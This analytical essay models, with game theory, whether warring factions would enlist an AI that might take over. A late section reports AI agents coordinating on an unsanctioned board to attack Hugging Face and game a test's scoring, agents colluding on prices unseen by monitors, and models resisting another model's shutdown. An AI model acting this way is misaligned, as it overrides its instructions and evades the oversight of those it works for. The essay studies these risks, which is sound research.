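In October 2025, hundreds of public figures, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement calling for a global ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support. Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied in *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (carried by Ground News) that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes this line as a precise statement of the logic of the AI race.

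A global ban would give China an advantage only if China ignored it. The objection therefore compares S (stopping alone) with P (neither side stopping), as the British memorandum on the Seistan railway did, and omits the case where both sides stop. It may still be true that China would cheat. An earlier AEI article, *Stop the AI Pause*, points out that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them.

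That example is a serious warning about relying on signatures, but it doesn't show which game the Soviet leaders thought they were playing. They might have cheated to gain an edge over a rival that was keeping its word, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Or they might have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, as in an assurance game that had gone wrong. Better inspection could prevent cheating driven by mistrust, by showing each side that the other was complying. It would prevent cheating for advantage only if the consequences of getting caught outweighed the gain.

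The same argument is more apt when only one side restrains itself. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) objected that this would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". That fairly describes S in the model, where the refraining faction probably loses and still faces p1. The objection doesn't show that the United States would gain by breaking a ban that China was keeping.

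Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similarly conditional argument in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. A country whose rivals use superintelligence may have to deploy its own or lose, and if everyone else has removed the restraints on their systems, it may have to give up human control of its own. This is a strong reason for P to exceed S. It is also a reason to expect p2 to exceed p1, because two factions trying to outpace each other would probably supervise their AIs less than one that was comfortably ahead.

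One can accept most of the competitive case and still think an agreement is possible. Beall (2025), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, urged the government to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers in days instead of months or years. But he said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that a deal with China might be possible with appropriate verification. Verification would help most in an assurance game, where each side lacks only confidence in the other.

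### When a dilemma does follow

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if p1 is low enough that the prize outweighs the danger. According to the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the usual argument against a moratorium rests on the hidden assumption that the harm from losing control of the AI would be smaller than the expected gain from supremacy. People who make the argument seldom defend that assumption, but it could be true.

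Some supporters of a ban accept that low odds of disaster would tempt someone. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, concedes that a state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the model, such a state might not need to be reckless. If enlisting guarantees victory unless the AI takes over, a 5% chance of takeover is worth running against a restrained rival whenever D is below 9. The article says that leaders who believe in such odds don't understand the threat, so its disagreement with the other camp is largely about p1.

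For the Manhattan Project, p1 really was very small. The project went ahead partly because Germany might build an atomic bomb first, and people who now argue for racing to superintelligence often use the same reasoning. But KU Leuven researchers point out that the bomb mainly threatened its target, and that its designers understood how it worked. If an AI were as predictable as the bomb turned out to be, the comparison would support enlisting it.

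ITIF comes close to claiming that AI is harmless. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), it described current systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" and said that calls for a ban rested on speculation. Taken literally, this would rule out both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, since the factions lose nothing when they all enlist a harmless AI.

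AI might also be worth having for reasons unrelated to the rival. ITIF mentions medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families, and a reader of the essay on the AI race suggested that a leader might see superintelligence as a chance to avoid dying of old age. The author doubted that government leaders think this way, though the heads of AI companies might. Such benefits would raise T. If both sides expected them after enlisting, they would also raise P, perhaps above R. These benefits matter more in a race to build an AI than in a war where one already exists, because a faction can ask an AI to help design medicines without putting it in charge of an army.

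## The case that shared danger makes it an assurance game

In TIME in 2023, the researcher Katja Grace disputed the competitive case, which treats advanced AI as a prize that one side or the other will win. She argued that either party in an ordinary arms race could at least in theory get ahead and win, but the winner of a race for advanced AI may be the AI itself, which can make rushing the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because he thinks Bob might do it anyway and bets that he can sprint more carefully than Bob.

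The sprinter is in an assurance game if he would rather walk whenever he is sure that Bob will walk. He would prefer this because, if the ice broke, he would fall into the water along with everyone else. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven calls such harm a public cost, and enough of it pushes T (the payoff from moving alone) below R (the payoff when neither side moves).

Grace offered no formal model. Several later papers address how much danger is enough to create an assurance game. Their answers differ in large part because some assume lasting safety when neither side moves, while others assume the contest continues by slower means.

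### Strength and danger together

Katzke and Futerman assume, as the racers do, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their survival first. But a system able to overwhelm the armies of the great powers could also overwhelm its owner if it escaped control. To give a decisive advantage, it would also need an edge over every rival AI, which suggests that progress around that level would be very fast, leaving little time to learn how to control each new system. A race makes this worse by drawing money and people away from research on control.

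In the war model, this means the danger rises with w, the chance that a lone enlister wins. Aschenbrenner also linked the two but concluded that leaders would race. Whether the result is a race or an assurance game depends on how fast the danger rises relative to w. With D (how much worse takeover is than defeat) at 2, the level of danger above which a faction should prefer mutual restraint is more than four times as high for an AI that guarantees victory as for one that gives a lone enlister a 60% chance of winning.

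Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Their argument doesn't need an estimate because it draws on defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states seek security rather than conquest. A state that only wants to survive gains nothing by defeating a rival that leaves it alone. If neither side builds superintelligence, both survive, so building it can only add risk.

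They do allow that such a state might still build superintelligence. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10%.

The assumption that restraint brings safety matters a lot, and it fails once the sides are at war. Suppose survival is worth 1, conquest and takeover are both worth 0, and the chance of takeover is 10% whether one side moves or both do. In peacetime, a state that builds alone is safe unless it loses control. In the war, a side that enlists the AI alone wins 80% of the time if there is no takeover.

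| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime race to build | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.00 | Assurance game |
| War with an existing AI | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.18 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The states in the two rows have the same fears and face the same AI. But a state at war has only an even chance of surviving if both sides refrain, so enlisting the AI can make it safer, and it prefers that both refrain only if the danger exceeds 37.5%. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion carries over to a war only if the danger is that high, takeover is clearly worse than defeat, or the war is at a stalemate that both sides could accept. For example, if D is 2 and each side values a stalemate at 0.7, T falls below R once p1 (the chance of takeover from one enlistment) exceeds 3.6%.

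The paper's payoff table doesn't match its argument. It gives each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the entries, read in the usual order, give the cooperator 2 and the defector 0. Each state would then do better to cooperate whatever its rival did, since 10 beats 0 and 2 beats 1, so neither would need to trust the other. But the text describes a game in which each state does better to defect if the other defects. Swapping the 2 and the 0 produces that game, so most likely the table lists the column player's payoff first or the authors transposed the two numbers.

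A reader of the paper raised a more serious objection, that it switches between the interests of citizens and those of states. Mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries while racing ahead alone is best for one of the states as a rational actor. How much this matters depends on the danger. Katzke and Futerman identify three: a war started by a rival that fears being left behind, loss of control of the AI, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the country that wins. Loss of control would ruin rulers and citizens alike, so the objection does not apply to that danger.

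Concentration of power is different, because the few people controlling the AI would gain what everyone else lost. The same is true in a war. An army run by an AI does not depend on soldiers who might refuse an illegal order, and a ruler who worries about a coup could see that as a reason to enlist the AI. Grace noticed a similar gap among companies. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a lot.

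### The point at which the dilemma ends

Abraham and colleagues assume that one of two countries will certainly develop artificial general intelligence, so restraint means a slower race and not the absence of one. Developing it first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the catastrophic risks of haste. The payoffs are then:

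R = (A + B)/2

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

P = (A + B)/2 − c

Subtracting gives the two comparisons that decide the game:

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by being faster than its rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma while c is smaller than that gain and becomes an assurance game, which the paper calls a coordination game, once c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the game changes when c passes 2.4. With c at 2, a country gets 6.4 by accelerating alone and 6 if neither accelerates, so it is tempted to accelerate. With c at 3, it gets only 5.4 by accelerating alone, which is less than the 6 it gets if neither does.

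The cost c drops out of the second line because a country whose rival has accelerated incurs it whether or not it accelerates too. The model therefore cannot produce Chicken, which needs T > R and S > P. If c is positive and T > R, the product must also be positive, so P > S. The paper's appendix suggests that Chicken could arise if the slower country were likelier to finish first and coming second were worth more than coming first, but those two reversals cancel out. In the example with c at 2, Chicken would appear only if joint acceleration cost more than 4.4.

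*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches the same pair of games from a different starting point, in which nothing happens if neither side builds. R is therefore 0. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and doom, meaning that the winner loses control of its AI, happens with probability q and costs X. A side that builds alone gets

T = (1 − q)W − qX

This falls below 0 when q is greater than W/(W + X). The limit is therefore 10%, as in the essay, if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The rival's choice matters in the same way as in Abraham and colleagues' model. P exceeds S by (1 − q)W, so a side whose rival builds should build too unless doom is certain.

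Although the essay starts from peace, its model fits the war surprisingly well. Peace lies halfway between winning and losing in the essay, and an even war is also worth half of victory. The essay's model is therefore the same as the war model in the case where enlisting alone guarantees victory and one enlistment is enough for a takeover. Real AIs would probably fall short of guaranteeing victory, which lowers the threshold:

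| Doom compared with winning, both measured from mutual restraint | Equivalent D | Threshold if a lone enlister always wins | Threshold if it wins 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally large | 0 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 9 times as large | 4 | 10% | 6.3% |
| 99 times as large | 49 | 1% | 0.6% |

One reader of the essay questioned its assumption that doom is worse than winning is good, since a winner might use its AI to shape the whole future according to its own values. If winning were three times as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 75%. But the essay also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so anyone who accepted both claims would have to think defeat three times as bad as doom. Someone could believe that about a particular enemy, but it would be a strange view of a typical war.

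### A pause that still produces a winner

Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed model, published as a preprint without peer review. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races has a safety level s of 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and therefore no chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C. If s is the state's own safety level and s′ is its rival's, then its payoff is

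(chance of winning) × (s − (1 − s)C) + (chance of losing) × (s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C)

The chance of winning depends on which state is ahead, on whether either of them races, and on σ (the Greek letter sigma), which measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a little extra speed nearly decides the race. When it is large, speed counts for less. Each state has two thresholds for C. Let k be its chance of losing if both make the same choice, and b be (1 − s)/σ, the boost from racing. It should pause if its rival pauses when

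C > kW(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1

and it should pause even if its rival races when

C > ksW(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

For two equal states, k is one half. If the winner takes everything, so that W is 1, the thresholds are:

| σ | Chance that a racer beats a state that pauses | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 68% | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |

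Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four "worlds". When the states are equal, a C below both thresholds produces Preemption, in which both race; a C between them produces Trust, the assurance game; and a C above both produces Safe Harmony, in which each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when the states are unequal, and in it the leader pauses while the one behind races.

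Greater uncertainty encourages restraint in this model because it makes speed less valuable. A state with a 68% chance of winning by racing gives up less by pausing than one with an 82% chance, so a smaller C is enough to deter it.

The paper also reports that a smaller winner's advantage, W, leaves more room for a pause. If W drops to 0.7 and σ is 0.1, the thresholds fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. But a safe loss is then worth 0.3 instead of 0, so the gap between winning and losing is only 0.7. D measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, in units of that gap, and the thresholds for D are still 1.59 and 8.86. W therefore has no separate effect. A milder defeat leaves more room for a pause because it makes catastrophe worse by comparison, and D already measures that.

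The model's main oddity is that when both states pause, one of them still wins the race, with perfect safety. If the states are equal and W is 1, each therefore has an expected payoff of 0.5. This is a careful race rather than a moratorium on superintelligence, and it assumes that going slowly removes all the risk. Still having a winner is a real weakness in a model of a proposed ban, but it suits the war, where one side may well win even if neither enlists the AI.

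A different feature of the model suits the war less well. Only the winner's safety level matters, so a state that pauses while its rival races prevents a catastrophe whenever it wins anyway. At a σ of 0.1 this happens 18% of the time, and it cuts the risk from 15% if both race to 12.3% if only one does. That reduction is the only reason for a state to pause against a rival that races. An enemy's AI, by contrast, could seize control before the side without one had a chance to win. If every lone enlistment carries the full 15% risk, the range of D that produces an assurance game changes considerably:

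| Chance that a lone enlister wins | Roussel and colleagues | War, one enlistment is enough | War, independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 1.30 | 1.30 to 1.62 |
| 68% | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The lower limits barely differ across the three versions. In each, a faction that thinks takeover is somewhat worse than defeat, and puts the chance of takeover at about one in seven, should refrain if it is sure its enemy will too. The upper limits depend almost entirely on what a second enlistment adds.

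### Whether the shared cost cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the same premise, that winner and loser would both bear the catastrophe, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that because both would bear it, the catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when each player moves, so the players race as if the risk did not exist, however large it is.

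The Lowy Institute's article similarly treated the risk as fixed, and the same answer applies. In Abraham and colleagues' algebra, c cancels out of P − S but not out of T − R, so the argument depends on the premise that somebody will eventually deploy the technology. A race to be first suggests this premise, since each player compares moving now with letting the other move first.

The premise is easier to defend for a technology that companies and governments will want for decades than for an AI that factions want for a war. Most of the reason for putting an AI in charge of an army ends with the war, so the factions might need to refrain from enlisting it only until a ceasefire.

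The pessimistic case is stronger when there are more rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical number of firms above which they all race, even though achieving artificial general intelligence would have negative expected value for them. Two is the smallest possible number of rivals, but a faction is often a coalition, and if each ally could enlist the AI on its own, a two-player game might be a poor model.

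Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint can be worthwhile even when the danger is not apocalyptic. In their model, a disaster only ends both firms' profits, and two firms whose capabilities advance in step with safety research run no risk. Suppose that the profits of two evenly matched firms grow by 20% a year when both race, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. Keeping in step with it lowers their growth by 10 percentage points a year, so both firms are better off doing so if racing carries a constant hazard of disaster of more than about 10% a year.

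Their results also show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when a firm would give up almost nothing by pacing. Faster safety research reduces that sacrifice, but even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, a firm that expects its rival to race can still do best to race.

### Cooperation without a catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues credit Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) and the paper by Katzke and Futerman with recasting the race as a trust dilemma. Young's paper fits that description awkwardly because the payoffs in its model include no term for a takeover or any other shared disaster. They rise with a developer's own capability and with a shared pool of knowledge, and fall as its rivals grow stronger.

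In Young's model, cooperation depends on repeated play. Developers keep cooperating because cheating brings future punishment, as long as audits detect it (with 80% reliability), sanctions are severe and the pool of knowledge is valuable enough. One condition in the proof gives punishment a higher payoff than cheating unless the punishment term has a minus sign, as Young presumably intended.

This is a way to escape a prisoner's dilemma by adding inspectors and penalties, so it isn't evidence that danger from the AI removes the dilemma. Enemies at war would also have trouble using it, because they are unlikely to pool their research and a faction that has lost the war can't punish anyone in the next round.

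### An AI that is already running

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a rival's compliance with an agreement, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see and would stand apart from civilian AI. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because the military and civilian uses of a general-purpose system look nearly the same and both will be everywhere. Enlistment resembles AI in general, since an AI that sorts supply requests could be switched to choosing targets on the same computers, perhaps with only a change of permissions. Both sides might prefer mutual restraint but have no good way to verify it.

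Secrecy also changes the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the more attractive breaking away becomes, since the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A faction that could hide an enlistment until its first big offensive would have a higher w than one whose enemy noticed within hours.

Because factions can enlist an existing AI quickly, a rival may be able to respond in time, which can also discourage enlisting first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a state's opponents likelier to race. The two-by-two table leaves this out because it treats the rival's choice as already made. In the prisoner's dilemma in the table of four games, a faction that enlists first gets 0.66 if its enemy does not respond, but 0.325 if the enemy notices and enlists in time to restore the balance. If the chance of such a response is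 above 48%, enlisting first is worth less than the 0.50 from mutual restraint. The faction then has no reason to move first, even though the payoffs in the table are the same and the AI is no more dangerous.

The war itself gives each side a reason to enlist the AI. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, each with some chance that the technology arrives, and let countries earn returns along the way. In the example where c had to exceed 2.4, suppose the chance of arrival is 10% a round and accelerating alone earns an extra 0.5 in every round before then. For countries that pick one speed and keep to it, c must now exceed 6.9. An AI commanding an army could produce similar gains, such as a captured town or an intercepted missile, for months before it could take over. The more of the benefit that comes before the danger, the larger the danger must be to keep either side from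 enlisting the AI.

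## The cases for chicken and for restraint whatever the rival does

If a second enlistment makes takeover much more likely, a faction whose rival has enlisted the AI may do better to hold back than to enlist it too and restore the military balance. The game is then Chicken if each faction would still enlist the AI when its rival holds back, and if neither would, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does.

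### Why the bolder side wins at Chicken

The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared Chicken with the prisoner's dilemma in a 1971 article on models of international politics. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes Chicken as a prisoner's dilemma with the two worst outcomes swapped, so that mutual conflict is worse than giving in to an aggressor.

The reversal also changes why anyone would attack. *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023) quotes a description of Chicken in which "one party willfully creates a conflict by challenging the other", endangering something both already enjoy. In the war, a faction would therefore enlist the AI only out of greed.

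Biologists call the same game hawk-dove. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) starts from a version in which two animals want one resource. Two doves share it, a hawk takes it all from a dove, and two hawks fight. If the fight costs less than the resource is worth, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it costs more, the game is Chicken. If a lone enlister always wins and runs no risk of takeover, the war follows this rule exactly, and the fight costs p2 × (2D + 1) times the prize. When D is 2, the cost exceeds the prize if p2 is above 20%.

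*GT-HarmBench* classes brinkmanship as Chicken. In its drone scenario, the defence minister's worst outcome by far is to keep to the limits while the rival's swarms outmatch the country's piloted aircraft, so the minister is not playing Chicken. The game would be Chicken if the minister feared both sides deploying swarms even more, for example because nobody could recall them.

In the earlier example of Chicken (w at 0.8, D at 2, and a takeover chance of 5% if one faction enlists the AI and 20% if both do), if one faction enlists it first and its enemy knows this, the enemy gets 0.09 by holding back and 0 by enlisting it too, so it holds back. The first mover gets 0.66, compared with 0.50 under mutual restraint, so each side has a reason to enlist the AI first. According to Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken*, Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, described this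 tactic as leaving the opponent the "last clear chance" to swerve.

The danger from the AI protects whoever enlists it first. The enemy could switch on its own AI the next day, but that would raise the chance of a takeover, which would harm the enemy too, from 5% to 20%. The more the enemy fears a takeover, the safer the first mover is. If D rises from 2 to 3, switching on its own AI lowers the enemy's payoff by 0.24 instead of 0.09, while the first mover's payoff falls only from 0.66 to 0.61. The first mover stops gaining from enlisting the AI only when D passes about 5.2.

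In the assurance game, a faction can deter its rival by warning "if you enlist, so will we", because enlisting is its best reply. In Chicken its best reply is restraint, so the same warning is a bluff. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a conditional commitment, in which one player binds itself to cooperate if the other does, as enough to get the other to cooperate. In Chicken that commitment fails unless the faction can also bind itself to retaliate when retaliating would hurt it.

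If both sides hurry and neither can see what the other is doing, the game has a third equilibrium, in which each enlists with a probability of 64%, leaving the other indifferent between enlisting and holding back. Both then enlist 41% of the time, the chance of takeover is about 10%, and each side's average payoff is 0.24, roughly half of what mutual restraint would give. The Lowy Institute article about a "suicide region" predicts that each state will launch an unfinished, unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first, which is the equivalent of the crash if the game is Chicken.

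A faction could also enlist the AI gradually. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time, with brinkmanship on both sides. Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk step by step until the opponent backs down. With an AI, a faction might hand over its supply trains first and its drones a week later, keeping its missiles for the next step.

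The usual ways of committing oneself work badly with an untrusted AI, though. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins because nobody can steer the car any more. If a faction makes its enlistment irreversible by locking out its human commanders, the AI can still act. Locking them out also raises p1, and the game is Chicken only if p1 is low (below 10.7% in this example). A commitment also has to be public to deter the rival, whereas a surprise offensive has to be secret. If two factions enlist in secret, each planning to announce it later, both will have enlisted before either can deter the other.

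Published models of the AI race seldom produce chicken. The closest outcome is what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which a cautious leader pauses and a weaker state races. In one case of their model, the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, speed matters a lot (σ of 0.1), and the winner takes everything. The weaker state can then raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses. If the loss from catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times the value of a safe win, the leader does best to pause and the weaker state to race, whatever the other does.

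That resembles the end of a game of Chicken, but the two states' positions, rather than a test of nerve, settle which of them gives way. The leader can also accept giving way because it still wins two times in three and, in this model, its victory is safe. A faction that faces an AI-led army without an AI of its own would have neither those odds nor that safety.

### When anyone's AI could be fatal

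Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* modeled this claim as a game in which each side gets 0 if both refrain and an enormous loss otherwise. The reader suggested calling it "Doomsday".

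The essay's author replied that refraining only *weakly* dominates in that game. It is never worse than building, but it is no better against a rival that builds, since everyone dies either way. The tie breaks if disaster is anything less than certain. Suppose one enlistment is enough to bring the full risk of takeover, and that risk is 99%. With w at 0.8 and D at 2, a faction whose enemy has enlisted the AI gets −1.978 by refraining and −1.975 by enlisting it too, so this is still technically an assurance game. But the difference is so small that a faction would enlist the AI only if it were all but certain that its enemy was doing so.

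Restraint dominates more robustly when the losing side's AI is also dangerous, a risk the essay's main model leaves out. In the same exchange, the essay's author accepted that including this danger can make restraint the only equilibrium for "the whole top part of the probability distribution". The size of that part depends on how capable the losing AI is.

Adding the loser's AI to the essay's model shows where the range begins. Let q be the chance that each side's AI is misaligned, independently of the other's, and let f be the chance that the losing side's AI, if misaligned, brings doom. Suppose doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. Once q exceeds 10%, a side should pause if its rival pauses, as before. Once f × q exceeds one ninth, it should also pause if its rival builds.

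| f (chance that a loser's misaligned AI brings doom) | Assurance game | Dominant restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | q from 10% to 11.1% | q above 11.1% |
| 50% | 10% to 22.2% | above 22.2% |
| 25% | 10% to 44.4% | above 44.4% |
| 10% | above 10% | only if doom is certain |

The war probably belongs nearer the top of this table than the race does, because an AI on the losing side of a war could command drones and missiles for weeks before the end, whereas a superintelligence that arrives second may never get the chance to act. But if both factions have enlisted copies of the same system, the copies will tend to go wrong together. The loser's AI then adds little to the danger the winner's has already created, and the war belongs lower in the table.

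Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about building superintelligence, and it applies only partly to enlisting an AI. If a superintelligence already exists and could kill everyone without an army, refusing it an army saves nobody, and R (the payoff when both refrain) falls along with the other payoffs. Restraint helps only if the AI is less capable and would need an army to take over.

### Whether two AIs would combine

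The danger added by a second enlistment depends partly on how the two AIs would treat each other. Suppose there is a 30% chance that both AIs are hostile to their users, with w at 0.8 and D at 2 as before. If only one faction enlists, its rival's human-run army has some chance of stopping a hostile AI. If both enlist, the AIs may join forces and always take over, or they may obstruct each other so often that the chance of takeover is only 4%.

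| | A human army stops a hostile AI five times in six (p1 = 5%) | A human army stops it half the time (p1 = 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs combine (p2 = 30%) | Chicken | Dominant restraint |
| The AIs check each other (p2 = 4%) | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

All four games appear even though the AIs are equally likely to be hostile in each. In the bottom row, a faction facing an AI-led enemy has reason to enlist its own AI both to restore the balance of the war and to make a takeover less likely. Anyone who expects rival AIs to restrain each other is therefore making a case for enlisting them, perhaps unintentionally.

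Some hope that AIs will check each other, since an AI that does not share human goals will probably not share another AI's goals either. People could then reward each AI for exposing the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* answers with a story about a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The colonisers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but they meet constantly and understand each other's hints. They soon use the tribe's secret offers to bargain with each other, and eventually they make each other better offers than the tribe can.

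The essay's general claim is that powerful parties combine against weaker ones when they can negotiate faster with each other than the weaker ones can with them or among themselves. Two human factions at war fit the description of the weaker parties, since their general staffs may barely talk to each other while their AIs probe each other's networks all day and perhaps handle the ceasefire talks.

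The essay also mentions more exotic routes, such as two AIs inspecting each other's code and then designing a successor whose goals blend theirs. Handing everything over to that successor might settle in advance how to divide the winnings. But the AIs would first have to learn to specify their own goals exactly, which human researchers cannot yet do for them. An AI could be good enough to win a war long before it could specify its goals that precisely.

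A reader objected that the essay was attacking a strawman. The reader argued that misaligned AIs are natural enemies because each wants power for its own ends. AIs that partly share human goals would form a coalition around humanity, and the others would band together only out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. This is some comfort to a faction whose AI is at least partly loyal, because the faction could use it against an enemy's rogue AI. But if both AIs are rogue, they would fall out after their joint victory, when both factions have already lost.

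If AIs might combine, a faction that refrained from enlisting one may command the only forces able to stop its enemy's AI. People still control its weapons, and its networks do not run on a system that might be a copy of the enemy's. In the left-hand column of the table, replacing that army's commanders with a second AI that combines with the first raises the chance of takeover from 5% to 30%. The refraining side's army is therefore a safeguard for the enlisting side too.

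But the enlister is trying to destroy this safeguard, and with w at 0.8 it will probably succeed. An AI with its own aims could fight loyally until the human army was gone and then turn on its users. If the AI is that patient, p1 rises towards p2 and the second enlistment adds little danger. The factions are then back in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

### What AI agents have done so far

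In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were sharing an unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% joined quickly.

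Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the other agents. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they expected it to help the whole group trick the test's scoring system, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

Two factions considering enlisting copies of one system should find this worrying, since it suggests that separate copies can start working together without anyone arranging it. It is much weaker evidence that rival AIs would do the same. All the agents came from one developer. About 95% were instances of a single internal research model, and the rest were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They were also all pursuing the same goal, a passing score. Nobody had ordered any of them to defeat the others, as each side in a war would order its AI to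 do.

Wijk and colleagues give other reasons for caution. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of their behavior. To get through the transcripts in six days, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and they warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

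Controlled experiments come a little closer to rivalry, because their agents can gain at each other's expense. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a market game in which AI sellers began within five cents of the competitive price and then set prices for 300 rounds. Even sellers running a small open model colluded tacitly, keeping prices high without any explicit agreement. In similar games, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar, patient agents sustained high prices and that differences between the agents weakened the collusion. A difference in size alone did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. The AIs of two enemy states would probably differ in more than size, which might weaken collusion between them somewhat.

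*Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. In about 58% of the models tested, the agents' actions showed signs of collusion, but AI judges found a clear increase in collusion in only about 11%. A general staff that monitored its AI's contacts with the enemy's AI might therefore miss much of their collusion.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from six developers, and all of them tried, without being asked, to protect another model from being shut down. They did so even when they recognised the other model as uncooperative. If models would also protect an enemy's AI, one ordered to destroy the enemy's data centres might secretly disobey.

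None of these experiments put two developers' models in charge of opposing forces, so any figure for p2 is largely a guess. A faction would at least order its AI not to deal with the enemy's, and such orders worked in the pricing games. There, most of the agents that researchers explicitly told not to collude cut their prices to about 30% below the competitive level. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had clear instructions too, to solve each task by one permitted method, and they went to great lengths to get around them.

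## Whether defeat by the rival is as bad as takeover by the AI

Whether the factions face an assurance game depends partly on how much each would mind losing to the other. Experiments can't measure this, although they may eventually show how likely rival AIs are to combine. Two general staffs could agree on every fact about the AI and still decide differently because one hates its enemy more.

In the model, D measures how much worse a faction considers takeover by the AI than defeat by its rival. When w, the chance that a lone enlister wins, is 0.8, lowering D from 2 to 0 raises the highest risk of takeover that a faction will accept to enlist the AI against a restrained rival from 10.7% to 37.5%. D is negative if the faction would rather lose to the AI than to its rival. For example, a faction that values takeover at a quarter of victory and defeat at zero would still be tempted to enlist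 the AI against such a rival until the risk passed 54.5%.

The limit reaches 100% when the faction values takeover at half a victory, the same as an even contest. Enlisting alone then leads either to a war it will probably win or to a takeover it considers no worse than the war it already has, so no amount of danger can deter it. If its enemy has already enlisted the AI, the faction has only a 20% chance of winning by refraining, so it will enlist too once it values takeover at more than 0.2 of a victory, however much danger that adds. Above that value, only the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game remain possible.

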